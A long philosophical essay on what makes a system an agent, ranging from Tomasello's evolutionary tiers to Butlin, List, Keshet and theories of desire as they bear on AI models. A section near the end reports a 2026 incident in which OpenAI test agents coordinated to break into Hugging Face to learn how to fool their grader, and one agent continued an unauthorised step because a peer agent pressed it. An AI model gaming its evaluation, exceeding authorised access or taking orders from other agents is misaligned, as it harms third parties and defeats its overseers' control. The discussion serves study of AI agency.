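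With humans, Tomasello adds partners rather than another tier inside the individual. Two people who hunt together have a joint goal, keep each other informed and correct each other, so the pair works as a single control system. *Cooperation Requires Large Brains*, Kling's review of the book, describes experiments in which a chimpanzee takes her reward and leaves if she gets it before her partner does. A young child stays with the task and doesn't collect her own reward until her partner has one too. Chimpanzees do hunt monkeys in groups, but emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency* notes that after a kill they all grab what they can, and those who joined the hunt get no priority over those who didn't. Tomasello suggests that early humans came to depend on each other for food, so someone who kept the whole catch would soon have had nobody to hunt with.

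In *Agency and Cognitive Development*, Tomasello (2024) finds the same order in childhood. Infants are goal-directed from birth. At 9 to 12 months they become intentional agents and begin to act jointly with others, and at 3 to 4 years children start to monitor their own thinking.

The scheme does not rank all animals. Tomasello leaves out crows and parrots, for instance, because they branched off from the line that led to humans, though he thinks they almost certainly evolved executive control of their own.

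### How far a thermostat gets

The thermostat has a target, a perception, a comparison and an action, which is the basic structure Tomasello finds in the lizard. But it has only one target, so it never has to drop one pursuit for another, as the frilled lizard does when it sees the snake. It also cannot choose among means, as the lizard can. If the heater breaks, the thermostat will keep signalling "on" while the room stays at 17 degrees, and it won't close the window or try a different heater.

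The thermostat also doesn't monitor its own decisions. If a lamp warms the thermometer to 20 degrees while the rest of the room is at 15, the thermostat leaves the heater off and cannot detect that the reading is misleading. An ape with evidence that its first judgement was wrong may look again.

An engineer could easily fix some of this. If a working heater should raise the temperature by 6 degrees in an hour, the thermostat could check the rise after an hour and, if it was less than 1 degree, switch to a second heater and report a fault. The improved device would choose between two means and monitor whether its actions were working. Few people would say it had reached the level of a squirrel, even though it would have a crude version of what Tomasello says squirrels have and lizards lack.

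The improved thermostat still lacks flexibility. The engineer foresaw a broken heater and wrote a rule for it, much as evolution equipped the spider with a routine for weaving webs. The new thermostat would deal with the lamp no better than the old one. By Tomasello's own argument, agency is for situations that nobody prepared the system to meet, so to decide whether a machine is an agent, we have to look at how it copes when something new goes wrong as well as at what parts it has.

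### Whether goal-directedness is enough

Some biologists and philosophers require much less for agency than Tomasello does. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, hold that there is no life without agency, and that even the basic processes inside a cell are a form of it. For example, a cell keeps its outer membrane at the right fluidity by adding more unsaturated fat when the membrane stiffens and more saturated fat when it loosens. This is feedback control, and Tomasello agrees that the regulation of body temperature follows the same model. But he is trying to explain what animals do, and keeping a body temperature of 37 degrees isn't something a person does in that sense.

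*Mind Everywhere* defines an agent as any system with the capacity to promote its goals, which can be a cell, a person or a social group. Following William James, it defines intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means. On these definitions, agency and intelligence are closely related, and the improved thermostat has a little of both.

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea accept that goals are common but hold that agents are only a subset of goal-directed systems. A system is goal-directed if it shows persistence, which means returning to its path after a disturbance, and plasticity, which means finding that path from different starting points. A dung beetle leaving a dung pile shows persistence by holding its course over stones and through grass, and plasticity by getting away from the pile wherever it starts.

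Babcock and McShea argue that the beetle's guidance comes from outside it. The beetle steers by polarised light in the sky, and when experimenters fitted beetles with shields that blocked the view overhead, the beetles could not find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea call any larger structure that directs a smaller thing within it a *field*. Gravity directs a rock down a well, so they count the rock as minimally goal-directed. The rock has next to no agency, because nothing inside it directs any other part of it.

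On this account, agency is direction from within. Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. A current is dragging one out to sea, while the other is swimming away from noisy children. Both move in a goal-directed way, but only the second swimmer's own wants control the movement. In their view, wants are also fields, large patterns of brain activity that direct the smaller motor centres within them. The more levels of such control a system contains, the more agency it can have. A bacterium has a little, a beetle more and a human far more. Even a hurricane has some, because its rotation shapes the eye at its centre.

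The theory's defenders welcome its surprising implication that a bacterium climbing a food gradient has *less* agency than one swimming aimlessly where there is no gradient, because the gradient partly controls the first bacterium's movement. A beetle with its eyes covered likewise gains agency as it gets lost. By the same reasoning, a thermostat without a thermometer that switched the heater by an internal rhythm would be more of an agent than a working one. Babcock and McShea reply that maximum agency isn't good for an organism, which does best when it gives up some control to use what its surroundings offer.

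That view is coherent, but it measures independence from the surroundings. Tomasello is interested in how well an individual can use information from its surroundings to pursue its goals, and a blindfolded beetle can hardly do that. He could still accept that agents are a subset of goal-directed systems, but he would define the subset by how a system makes decisions. This would exclude the hurricane because it makes no comparisons.

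Feedback can also explain too little. A squirrel that hides a nut in autumn isn't correcting a shortage of food, because the shortage is still months away. Tomasello can say that the squirrel has the inherited goal of hiding nuts, and that planning in the executive tier lets animals respond to imagined errors as well as present ones. But then imagination explains much of the behaviour, and feedback explains less of it. *re smtm negative feedback on negative feedback*, an essay about another attempt to explain the whole brain by feedback control, argues that the idea contains an important truth but is overstated. The same seems true of Tomasello's version.

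### What would count as monitoring in a machine

If feedback alone is too weak a requirement for agency, one could also require a machine to monitor its own decisions. Some writers think AI systems already do this. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes current systems built from language models as capable of "thinking about their own thinking", because they break goals into parts, use tools and evaluate their own work.

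Programs of this kind often have the model review its answer. This improves many answers, but it shows only that a programmer scheduled a review. The apes looked into the tubes when they lacked information and skipped the check when they already had it. A machine that reviews everything, or reviews whenever the prompt tells it to, has not shown that it can detect when it lacks information.

It is also not enough for a model to write that it is unsure. Metacognition is the monitoring of one's own mental processes. In *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014) distinguish a kind that serves control within an individual from a kind that produces reports individuals can share, as when a hunter tells a companion how sure he is of what he saw. A language model has been trained on a vast number of such reports and can produce appropriate ones whether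 or not anything inside it tracks how likely it is to be right. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore treat models' self-reports as weak evidence.

The requirement shouldn't be too demanding, though. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* points out that an organism can monitor its pursuit of a goal without being aware of it, and without having thoughts about its own thoughts. A machine would need some internal signal that tracks how likely it is to succeed and changes what the machine does next.

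A version of the tube experiment could test whether an AI system monitors its own knowledge. An experimenter would give the system two files, one of which contains a figure it needs, and impose a small penalty for opening either. In some trials, the experimenter would first show it where the figure is. A system that monitors its own knowledge should open a file mainly when it hasn't seen the answer, check more often when a mistake would be more serious, and skip the second file when it has already ruled out the first. Success would be more convincing if the system had no training on similar tasks, for the same reason that hundreds of practice trials weaken the evidence from monkeys.

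A related experiment, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), measured how fully models use their abilities toward a given goal. It estimated each model's abilities from subtasks, then tested whether the model used them on full tasks that required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of what their abilities allowed, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only moderately. By this standard a thermostat does very well, since it uses all of its very small ability to reach its one target. A system can therefore be fully goal-directed in this sense without having an executive tier.

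In a September 2025 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Tomasello advised AI researchers to study biological agents. His advice is based on his evolutionary scheme, in which language arrived late, as a way of coordinating shared agencies among creatures that had long controlled their own behaviour.

Language models developed in the opposite order, with text prediction first and control added later. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that brains are fundamentally organised for layered feedback control of the body, and that prediction is a by-product. The paper expects a bottleneck between a language model and the program around it, but argues that this division also makes the system easier to modify and oversee. A control system built in this order could still work, so the order alone does not rule out agency. It does make it risky to assume that a model that talks like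 a person also has the layers of control that people had before they could talk.

Tomasello's book leaves open whether a machine could be a real agent. The clearest difference he sees between existing machines and living agents is that animals flexibly direct their attention to obstacles and opportunities that bear on their goals. This is a difference in behaviour, so engineers could in principle build machines that do the same.

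### Many goals over a long time

Even a machine that passed the file test would be pursuing one goal at a time, and Zador thinks the hard part is managing several. He defines agency as the ability to pursue goals autonomously over extended periods, and his example is a mouse that raids a pantry day after day. The mouse has to eat, but it also has to stay warm, avoid the cat and find a mate, and these goals regularly conflict.

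A second target can conflict with the thermostat's first. Suppose the owner also wants to spend no more than €4 a day on heating. At six in the evening, the room is at 17 degrees, 3 below the target, and the owner has already spent the €4. One feedback loop would turn the heater on and the other would keep it off. The engineer could set an exchange rate, so that each degree below the target counts as much as 50 cents over the budget. The 3 degrees then count as €1.50, so the heater goes on if heating the room would cost another €1. But the right exchange rate changes when the owner goes on holiday or brings home a newborn baby. Animals adjust such trade-offs all the time. For example, a hungry mouse takes risks that a well-fed one avoids.

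Zador doubts that engineers can get this ability by joining separate modules for perception, planning and action. He compares the attempt to early work on computer vision. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to simple features such as edges, and others that combine information over a larger area. Researchers then tried to build machine vision piece by piece, with one method for detecting edges and another for inferring shape from shading. For decades the resulting systems were brittle, and a change of lighting could make them fail.

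The comparison with machine vision also supports a more hopeful conclusion, that agency might arrive through large-scale training before anyone can explain how an animal balances its goals. Machine vision eventually succeeded, and Zador concedes that it is debatable how much anyone came to understand about vision as a result. He also wrote that nobody could yet trust an agent based on a language model to submit a grant proposal through a government website. That example looks dated given OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts of October 2026.

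The manuscripts do not answer Zador's main point, however, because each problem came with a single objective and nothing else competed for the model's effort. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also warns against equating work on long tasks with agency in a stronger sense, though it adds that longer tasks give evaluators a longer stretch of behaviour to examine. A better test of his claim would be to have a system run a laboratory for a year, with a budget, safety rules and several unfinished experiments competing for the same equipment, and no fixed rule for trading these off against each other.

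## What makes a goal the system's own

An AI system that ran a laboratory for a year would have to balance many goals, but people would have chosen all of them. A finance office would set the budget, a regulator would set the safety rules and scientists would choose the experiments. People have long objected that such a machine has no goals at all, because the goals belong entirely to whoever made or operates it. In *Math for AI Safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine accepts this objection for calculators and compilers but not for AI agents. He observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

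A goal can come from someone else and still be one's own. A courier delivers a parcel because a dispatcher told her to, but when she finds the road closed, she looks for another way because she wants to get there. So anyone who objects that somebody else supplied the machine's goal must also show that the machine, unlike the courier, never makes that goal its own. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to make a goal one's own. Some look at what best explains the system's behaviour, some at how the system learned, and some at whether its states mean anything to it.

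### Goals as the best explanation

For Dennett, a system has a goal if treating it as having one predicts its behaviour better than rival descriptions do. He distinguishes three stances we can take to predict a system. From the physical stance, we use its material and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its designer built it to do, as when we trust an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires and work out what it should do given both. Supposing that a falling rock wants to reach the ground does not improve our predictions, but treating a chess opponent as wanting to win does, because we could not work out her moves from the physics of her brain.

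Critics object that this makes a system's goals depend on the observer. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) replies that when a goal successfully explains a system's behaviour, this is evidence that the system has the goal, but it isn't what having the goal consists in. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what their ability consists in. Physicists likewise believe in gravity because it explains what they observe.

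List thinks that an AI system would have free will if it could act on beliefs and desires, if more than one course of action were open to it, and if its beliefs and desires controlled what it did. He argues that even a deterministic program can have more than one course of action open to it. A description of every logic gate may allow only one next step, but a description of the program's beliefs and goals leaves out detail and can allow several.

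The condition about control suggests a practical test. A goal controls an action if the system wouldn't have taken that action without the goal, and would still have taken it with the goal in slightly different circumstances. Suppose a looped model has to find a cheap flight to Lisbon. Its searches change if the user replaces Lisbon with Oslo, but it keeps looking for flights to Lisbon if an unrelated website goes down. The goal explains both results in a few words, whereas nobody could understand them from a printout of the billions of numbers inside the model.

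List ascribes choice to a system only when that is clearly the better explanation, which excludes thermostats and simple chess programs. We can say that a chess program picks the move with the best score, but we can also describe it without mentioning choice, as a rule that leads from each position to the next. The chess case is less clear than he suggests, because the easiest way to state the rule is to say that it picks the highest-scoring move. List grants in a note that someone could make this objection. His standard also seems to depend on how much people understand. If researchers found a simple mechanical description of a language model, they would lose their reason to ascribe goals to it, although the model itself hadn't changed. List can reply that they would have discovered that they were wrong to ascribe goals to it earlier, since on his view the evidence for a goal can be misleading.

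Language models also give inconsistent answers to different users, which suggests that they lack stable beliefs. List responds with Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that accurate beliefs could help a model predict text, so training might produce them as a by-product. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that encode places and dates. This is decent evidence that models represent the world, but much weaker evidence that they have goals, because a system can represent the world without aiming to change it.

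Many AI systems act only when someone prompts them, but List doesn't think this disqualifies them as agents. He compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. On his view, the model in the flight example could count as pursuing a goal while it searches, even if it does nothing before or afterwards. But while the test of control can detect a goal in a system, it doesn't show where the goal came from, because the result would be the same if the model had come up with Lisbon by itself.

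### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a frame of reference, by which they mean a set of prior commitments about what to count. They start from four marks of agency in the earlier literature. An agent has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts what it does in order to reach that goal. A thermostat set to 20 degrees shows how each mark depends on a choice:

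1. *Boundary.* The thermostat could be the box on the wall or the box together with the heater. The box alone puts out an electrical signal, while the box and heater together put out heat.
2. *Source of action.* If an observer considers only the room, the box and the heater, the switching starts in the box. If she adds the person who set the dial, it seems to start with that person. Abel and colleagues draw here on work by Kenton and colleagues, whose method for finding agents in a causal model gives results that depend on which variables the model includes.
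3. *Goal.* Keeping the room at 20 degrees seems an obvious goal. But an observer can also credit a broken thermostat, which always gives the same output, with the goal of giving that output, or credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers who try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour have a similar problem. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour at all, because every action is then equally good. They need some further principle to exclude trivial goals.
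4. *Adaptation.* The thermostat's output changes when the room gets colder, but its rule for switching never changes. It adapts if any change of output counts, and doesn't if only a change of rule counts.

This makes agency relative but still real. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and both are facts. Similarly, once an observer has settled the four choices, whether the thermostat qualifies as an agent is a matter of fact.

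The comparison with motion makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, though. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues leave even the mathematical definition of a frame to later work. Some of their choices also look like choices about what a word means. Two people who disagree about whether the thermostat adapts may agree on everything it does but use "adapt" differently. Some frames are also better than others. Abel and colleagues call the choice arbitrary, but they also suggest that Dennett's test of usefulness could help to select a frame, and a frame that attributes goals to rocks would fail that test.

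Levine describes a test that separates a thermostat from a more capable agent, even if both have goals. If someone wires the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will respond to a cold room by making it colder. It can keep the room at its set temperature only while the equipment around it stays the same. A person in that room would notice the problem and switch the machine off. Levine also explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep doing well when researchers alter the mechanisms around them and tell them what has changed. Under certain conditions, researchers who know such an agent's goal can work out an approximately correct causal model of its surroundings from its choices alone. The theorem gives a precise sense in which some goal-seekers are more robust than others, though it doesn't show whether the agent stores that model anywhere.

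What counts as the system also matters for the objection about makers and users, as it did in the dispute over Soares's argument. The goal is an outside instruction if the system is the language model alone, but part of the system if the harness and the stored prompt are included. The objector and his opponent may therefore be talking about different systems.

### Goals that come from learning

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) looks to a system's history for the source of its goals. He begins with Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that this requires learning. Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and learning connects that state to pecking because of this correlation. Dretske counts the pecking as an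 action.

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too weak, because AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, also meets them. It develops an internal pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connects that pattern to the label "panda" because of the correlation. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. It has a function, but that isn't enough to make it an agent, since a heart has the function of pumping blood and isn't an agent.

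The image classifier AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the training procedure supplies the correct answer for each example. Its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system gets a reward instead of the correct answer, and its actions affect its later inputs, so it has to learn which actions make later rewards possible. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour. On his account, a system is an agent if it has learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a certain kind of process. The process must be sensitive to how the system's outputs change its later inputs, and it must promote some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

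A small maze shows how this works. A robot mouse starts at a junction. If it turns left, it finds a crumb worth 1 point and the run ends. If it turns right, it enters an empty corridor, and if it then goes forward, it finds cheese worth 10 points. The mouse keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow from taking action a in place s. After each step, it calculates an error:

δ = R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

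R is the reward the mouse has just received, s′ is the place it has reached, and a′ is the action it currently estimates to be best there. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The mouse then adds half of the error to its old estimate. All estimates start at 0.

Suppose the mouse turns right on its first run. The corridor is empty and the mouse's estimates there are still 0, so the error is 0 and the estimate for turning right stays at 0. When the mouse goes forward and finds the cheese, the error is 10, and the estimate for going forward rises to 5. On the second run, turning right leads to the corridor, where the best action now has an estimate of 5. The error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the estimate for turning right rises to 2.25. That is already more than the crumb is worth, although turning right itself has never earned a point. After many runs, the estimates settle at 9 for turning right and 1 for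 turning left.

The experimenter now removes the cheese and puts the mouse directly into the corridor repeatedly, until its estimate for going forward has fallen to practically 0. When she returns it to the junction, its estimate for turning right is still 9, because it hasn't made that turn since the cheese disappeared. It turns right and finds nothing, and the estimate falls to 4.5, then to 2.25, 1.13 and 0.56 on the next three runs. The crumb looks better only after these four wasted trips. This is model-free control, which stores the values of actions but no map of where they lead. It resembles what psychologists call habit.

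A second mouse uses model-based control. It learns a map of where each action leads and records what it found in each place. When it finds the cheese gone, it changes one entry in the record. Back at the junction, it looks ahead along both routes, gets 1 for the left and 0 for the right, and turns left on the first run. Psychologists call this behaviour goal-directed, in a narrower sense than usual, because it changes as soon as the animal learns that the outcome has lost its value.

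Butlin counts both mice as agents because both have learned to turn right for the sake of what comes later. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin also holds that systems that search forward through a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. The maze makes this plausible, because the second mouse takes into account that the cheese is gone, which is a good reason to turn left, when it calculates which way to turn. The first mouse has only the number 9, which sums up its past successes and contains no information about cheese.

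On Butlin's account, whether a system is an agent depends partly on how it learned. A robot programmed with the whole route through a maze isn't an agent, however well it performs. Nor is a program that plans with a map it was given and never learns. A system that learned in the right way is still an agent after its developers stop its learning, because its outputs still result from that learning. But if someone records the choices of a mouse that learned the maze and trains a second system on them by supervised learning, the second system isn't an agent. Even if it makes the same turn every time, it was trained only to match the recorded choices.

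Someone who shares Dennett's view would reject that last verdict, since anything that predicts the mouse's behaviour predicts the copy's equally well. The disagreement matters in practice because developers often train smaller language models on text from larger ones. Butlin is probably right that the two histories explain the same behaviour differently. It is harder to see why that difference should decide whether a system is an agent now, especially if the copy could also cope with mazes that weren't in the recordings.

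His account does give a good answer to the objection about makers. The programmer chose the rewards, but only the mouse has estimates shaped by those rewards, and those estimates explain only the mouse's behaviour. On one theory, which ties desires to the states that drive reward-based learning, the mouse might even want cheese. Training can also produce a goal that nobody chose. Levine describes a video game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still played skilfully but headed for the right-hand end. Its makers wanted it to get the coin, so the goal of heading right seems to have been the agent's own.

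### What this implies for language models

Butlin concluded in 2022 that models trained only to predict text are not agents. During that training, a model's predictions don't affect the text it receives next, so it can't learn to exploit its effects on later inputs. When the model generates text, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but training has never rewarded it for choosing one word to prepare for another. Butlin noted that some developers had begun to add reinforcement learning, and that a model good at predicting how people would reply had one of the main requirements for model-based control.

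Developers have since added much more training. Levine lists training that rewards models for correct mathematics and working code, and training that shapes a model's character. Whether this makes a model an agent on Butlin's account depends partly on what counts as one action. Butlin excludes systems that solve bandit problems, which resemble a row of slot machines with different payouts. The player's choice affects what she wins but not which machines she faces next. If a model's whole answer is a single action, training it on single answers is a bandit problem, and the model is not an agent. If each word is an action, earlier words change the situation in which the model chooses later ones, and the model may well be an agent. Deciding what counts as one action is the kind of choice that Abel and colleagues say an observer has to make.

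Tool use largely removes the ambiguity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training in which models act on isolated virtual computers. When a model runs a program, reads the error message and tries again, its inputs depend on its earlier actions. If the reward depends on the outcome of the whole attempt, the training has the structure Butlin requires. His argument therefore supports calling such models agents whose general goal is to succeed at the kinds of task their training rewarded. The user's prompt then supplies the particular task, as the dispatcher supplies the courier's address. But Butlin uses "goal" in a thin sense, and he says explicitly that he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

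### Whether the goal means anything to the system

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models have no aims or commitments of their own. His argument depends on intentionality, which is what philosophers call the way a thought or sentence is about something. When a woman sees a dog in a yard and thinks "there is a dog", her thought is about the dog, and it means something to her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer's reading of 22 degrees seems to be about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet calls the woman's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived.

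His argument then has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose actions express commitments that it can answer for.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and the ability to take their actions as their own.

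Keshet concludes that language models are not morally responsible for anything. In support of the fourth premise, he points out that the software often draws the next token at random from the model's probabilities, which makes the output unpredictable but doesn't make anyone its author. A model may also write that people ought to keep their promises and then justify breaking one in another conversation. Keshet thinks the model cannot reconcile the two or treat either as binding. A person who has broken a promise can recognise that she has done so, and either stand by the promise or disown it.

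Keshet is right that sampling is not choosing, but this does little to show that models cannot choose. The software can take the most probable token each time, which removes the randomness without changing the rest of the calculation. If a model decides anything, it does so in the calculation that makes one continuation more probable than another, so random sampling at the end doesn't affect whether it can choose.

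Keshet also writes that training does not use sampling. This is true of learning to predict text but not of reinforcement learning, where the model learns from attempts it has sampled itself. According to Butlin, reinforcement learning is the part of training that produces goals. Keshet does discuss models that reason in steps, but replies that they still select text by learned statistical patterns. List would answer that a statistical description can be correct without being the only correct one. People, for example, vote for reasons even though their neurons follow the laws of chemistry.

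One might also reply that human goals have outside causes. Nobody chooses to get hungry, and a person's ambitions depend heavily on her parents, schooling and luck. List points out that nobody would have free will if it required control over everything that had shaped one's personality and preferences. So the fact that a developer or user caused a model's goal isn't enough to show that the goal isn't the model's own.

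This refutes the simple objection about makers and users, but not Keshet, who accepts that a free action can have prior causes. He asks what the agent can do with a goal once it has one. A woman whose parents pushed her into medicine can come to endorse the career or give it up, and either decision makes her more than a product of their wishes. Researchers can test part of this by checking whether a model keeps a commitment from one conversation to the next, notices when it has broken one, and gives up a goal when it learns of a good reason to. Keshet also requires that the goal mean something *to* the model, and it is hard to see what observation could settle that. Some theorists would say such meaning comes from an organism's need to keep itself alive, which would at least explain why a goal can mean something to the woman but not to the thermometer.

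Even if every premise is true, the argument is about moral responsibility, not about whether a system has its own goals. Hardly anyone blames a cat for killing a bird, but catching the bird is still the cat's own goal. A model could likewise fail all of Keshet's conditions for responsibility and still have goals in the sense that matters for psychological agency.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Levine cites the attack as a case in which hundreds of agents adopted a goal "supplied by another AI agent and not by any human," which would mean that the goal was not their maker's or a user's.

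The main reports support him, with some qualifications. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns of misbehaviour that contributed to the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation contacted each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. But people had set the original tasks, which were computer security exercises. Many were impossible, and stuck agents began looking for ways to fool the program they thought would grade them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. The plan to attack came from other agents, but it grew out of an attempt to pass a test that people had set. Several agents coordinated the work and handed out assignments, so the plan did not come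 from a single agent either.

The incident is still hard to reconcile with the view that a machine's goals belong to its maker or user. OpenAI didn't want the attack, and the agents had been instructed to solve each exercise only in the intended way. Predictions based on OpenAI's wishes would have been badly wrong, but someone who assumed the agents had the goal of fooling the grader would have predicted much of what they did. That is the kind of evidence Dennett and List ask for. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group.

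It is less clear that the agents had made the goal their own in Keshet's sense. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it thought the next step was unauthorised. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and continued. OpenAI believes the agents' habit of collaborating came from training in which they were supposed to work together, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents may have treated each other's requests as instructions. A courier who delivered parcels for anyone who gave her an address would pursue a goal on every trip but have very little say in which goals she pursued.

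Some other agents saw what the group was doing, called it unethical and took no part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Keshet would presumably say that a refusal is generated text like any other, but these agents also behaved differently from those that joined, so the refusals were not only text. Whether they expressed anything like a commitment depends on how stable the refusals were. A researcher could test this by putting the same agents under the pressure that moved the hesitant one, an urgent message from a peer and a short deadline, and seeing which still refused. OpenAI is now developing training meant to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. If it works, the models' steadiness will have come from outside, but much of a person's steadiness comes from outside too.

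## Whether an agent must have desires

Some of the agents in OpenAI's tests refused to join the attack on Hugging Face and called it unethical. They may have wanted to avoid doing harm. But someone who thinks that language models want nothing would say they only wrote what a person with that want would have written. This view leads to a short argument that language models are not agents:

1. Nothing can act unless it has a desire.
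2. Language models have no desires.
3. Therefore, language models do not act.

Both premises can sound obvious. But "desire" has several meanings, and the argument works only if some single meaning makes both premises true.

### Whether action requires desire

On Davidson's account, action requires desire as well as belief. Believing that it is going to rain doesn't make someone take an umbrella unless they also want to stay dry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), philosophers since Anscombe have compared a belief to a statement, which is true if it fits the world, and a desire to an order, which succeeds if the world comes to fit it.

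Some philosophers, including John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon, think that a judgement about what is good can move someone to act without any earlier desire. Suppose a mother goes to a parents' meeting because she judges that she ought to, although she would much rather stay at home. If a desire is whatever moves a person to act, she must have wanted to do what she ought to do, since otherwise she would have stayed at home. But the second premise is then much harder to defend, because anything that steers a model toward a result might also be a desire. If a desire is a feeling like longing, it is easier to believe that models have none, but the mother seems to have acted without one.

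### Desire as a tendency to act

The most widely held theory of desire ties it to action. In its simplest version, a creature desires something if it tends to act in ways that bring that thing about. A woman with a stutter is a standard counterexample, because she tends to stutter but doesn't want to. Most defenders therefore say that a creature desires something if it tends to do whatever it *believes* will bring that thing about. Someone who wants a mango goes to the fridge if she thinks there is one in it, and to the shop if she thinks there isn't. A stutter doesn't depend on beliefs in this way.

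Dennis Stampe found a counterexample to the improved version. A nervous tennis player believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and his nerves make him serve that way, even though he doesn't want to double-fault. One response is that a desire must have the function of producing what it is about, and that the player's belief has no such function.

Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on radios is harder to answer. Whenever this man sees a radio that is off, he goes out of his way to press whatever button he believes will turn it on. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he gets no pleasure from turning radios on. Many philosophers find it odd to say that he wants the radios on. Nobody could act on some other apparent desires, such as the desire that pi were a rational number, but defenders can call these wishes rather than desires.

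Under the action theory, it is unclear whether a model trained only to predict text has desires. The model tends to continue text plausibly, but a tendency isn't enough, since the woman tends to stutter without wanting to. To want plausible text, the model would have to choose its words because of what it believed they would bring about, and prediction training doesn't reward that, as Butlin pointed out. A model trained by reinforcement learning to repair software is a much better candidate for having desires. If it runs the tests, finds that a repair has failed and tries another, it is behaving like the person looking for a mango.

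On this theory, it doesn't matter whether the model feels anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that even a simple reinforcement learning program could count as having beliefs if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goal. So the theory that best supports the link between action and desire also implies that many current models probably have desires.

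### Desire as a tendency to feel pleasure

The philosopher Galen Strawson suggested that desire is more closely connected to pleasure than to action. He imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who care deeply about the local weather but can't do anything about it. They seem to want sunshine, even though they have no tendency to act.

Strawson proposes that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleased when one believes it has happened. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, points out that some desires disappear too soon for this. Charlotte wants to see an obscure sport again, but only because she doesn't know whether she ever will. If she believed she was going to see it, she would lose interest, so she would not be pleased when it happened. Smithies therefore explains desire by how people feel when they *imagine* what they want. Charlotte enjoys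 imagining that she is watching the sport, and on this account that is enough for her to want to watch it.

Smithies argues that this theory explains why desires give people reasons to act. A man who enjoys the thought of tasting gin has some reason to order it, but the man with the radios has no reason to turn them on, because the thought of doing so doesn't appeal to him. Smithies also uses David Lewis's case of a madman whose pain feels like anyone else's but moves him to prolong it, so he keeps his hand over a flame. His behavior suggests that he wants the pain to go on, but how it feels to him suggests that he wants it to stop, which seems closer to the truth.

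The pleasure theory also has counterexamples. Someone may enjoy imagining a life alone in the woods without wanting to leave his family. Smithies replies that he does want to, a little, but wants other things much more. Another man, whose car has broken down, may want to walk a long way in the hot sun to get the beer he needs, though he doesn't enjoy the thought of the walk. Smithies says that he takes pleasure in it as a means to the beer, but this sounds strained. According to a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Timothy Schroeder raised a different worry, that in mild depression pleasure fades more than desire does.

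If Smithies is right, a being that feels nothing has no desires. A bare model would then have no desires unless it is conscious. Reinforcement learning doesn't change that, since the reward is only a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the weights. But the pleasure theory also undermines the claim that action requires desire. The man with the radios uses his beliefs to choose how to turn them on, so he seems to act, yet Smithies says he has no desire to turn them on. Anyone who uses this theory to show that models have no desires therefore needs another reason to think that they don't act.

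### Desire as a source of learning

Schroeder, later joined by Nomy Arpaly, concluded that the brain's system for learning from reward produces the usual effects of desire. On their theory, to desire something is to be organised so that getting it counts as a reward, where a reward is anything that triggers this kind of learning.

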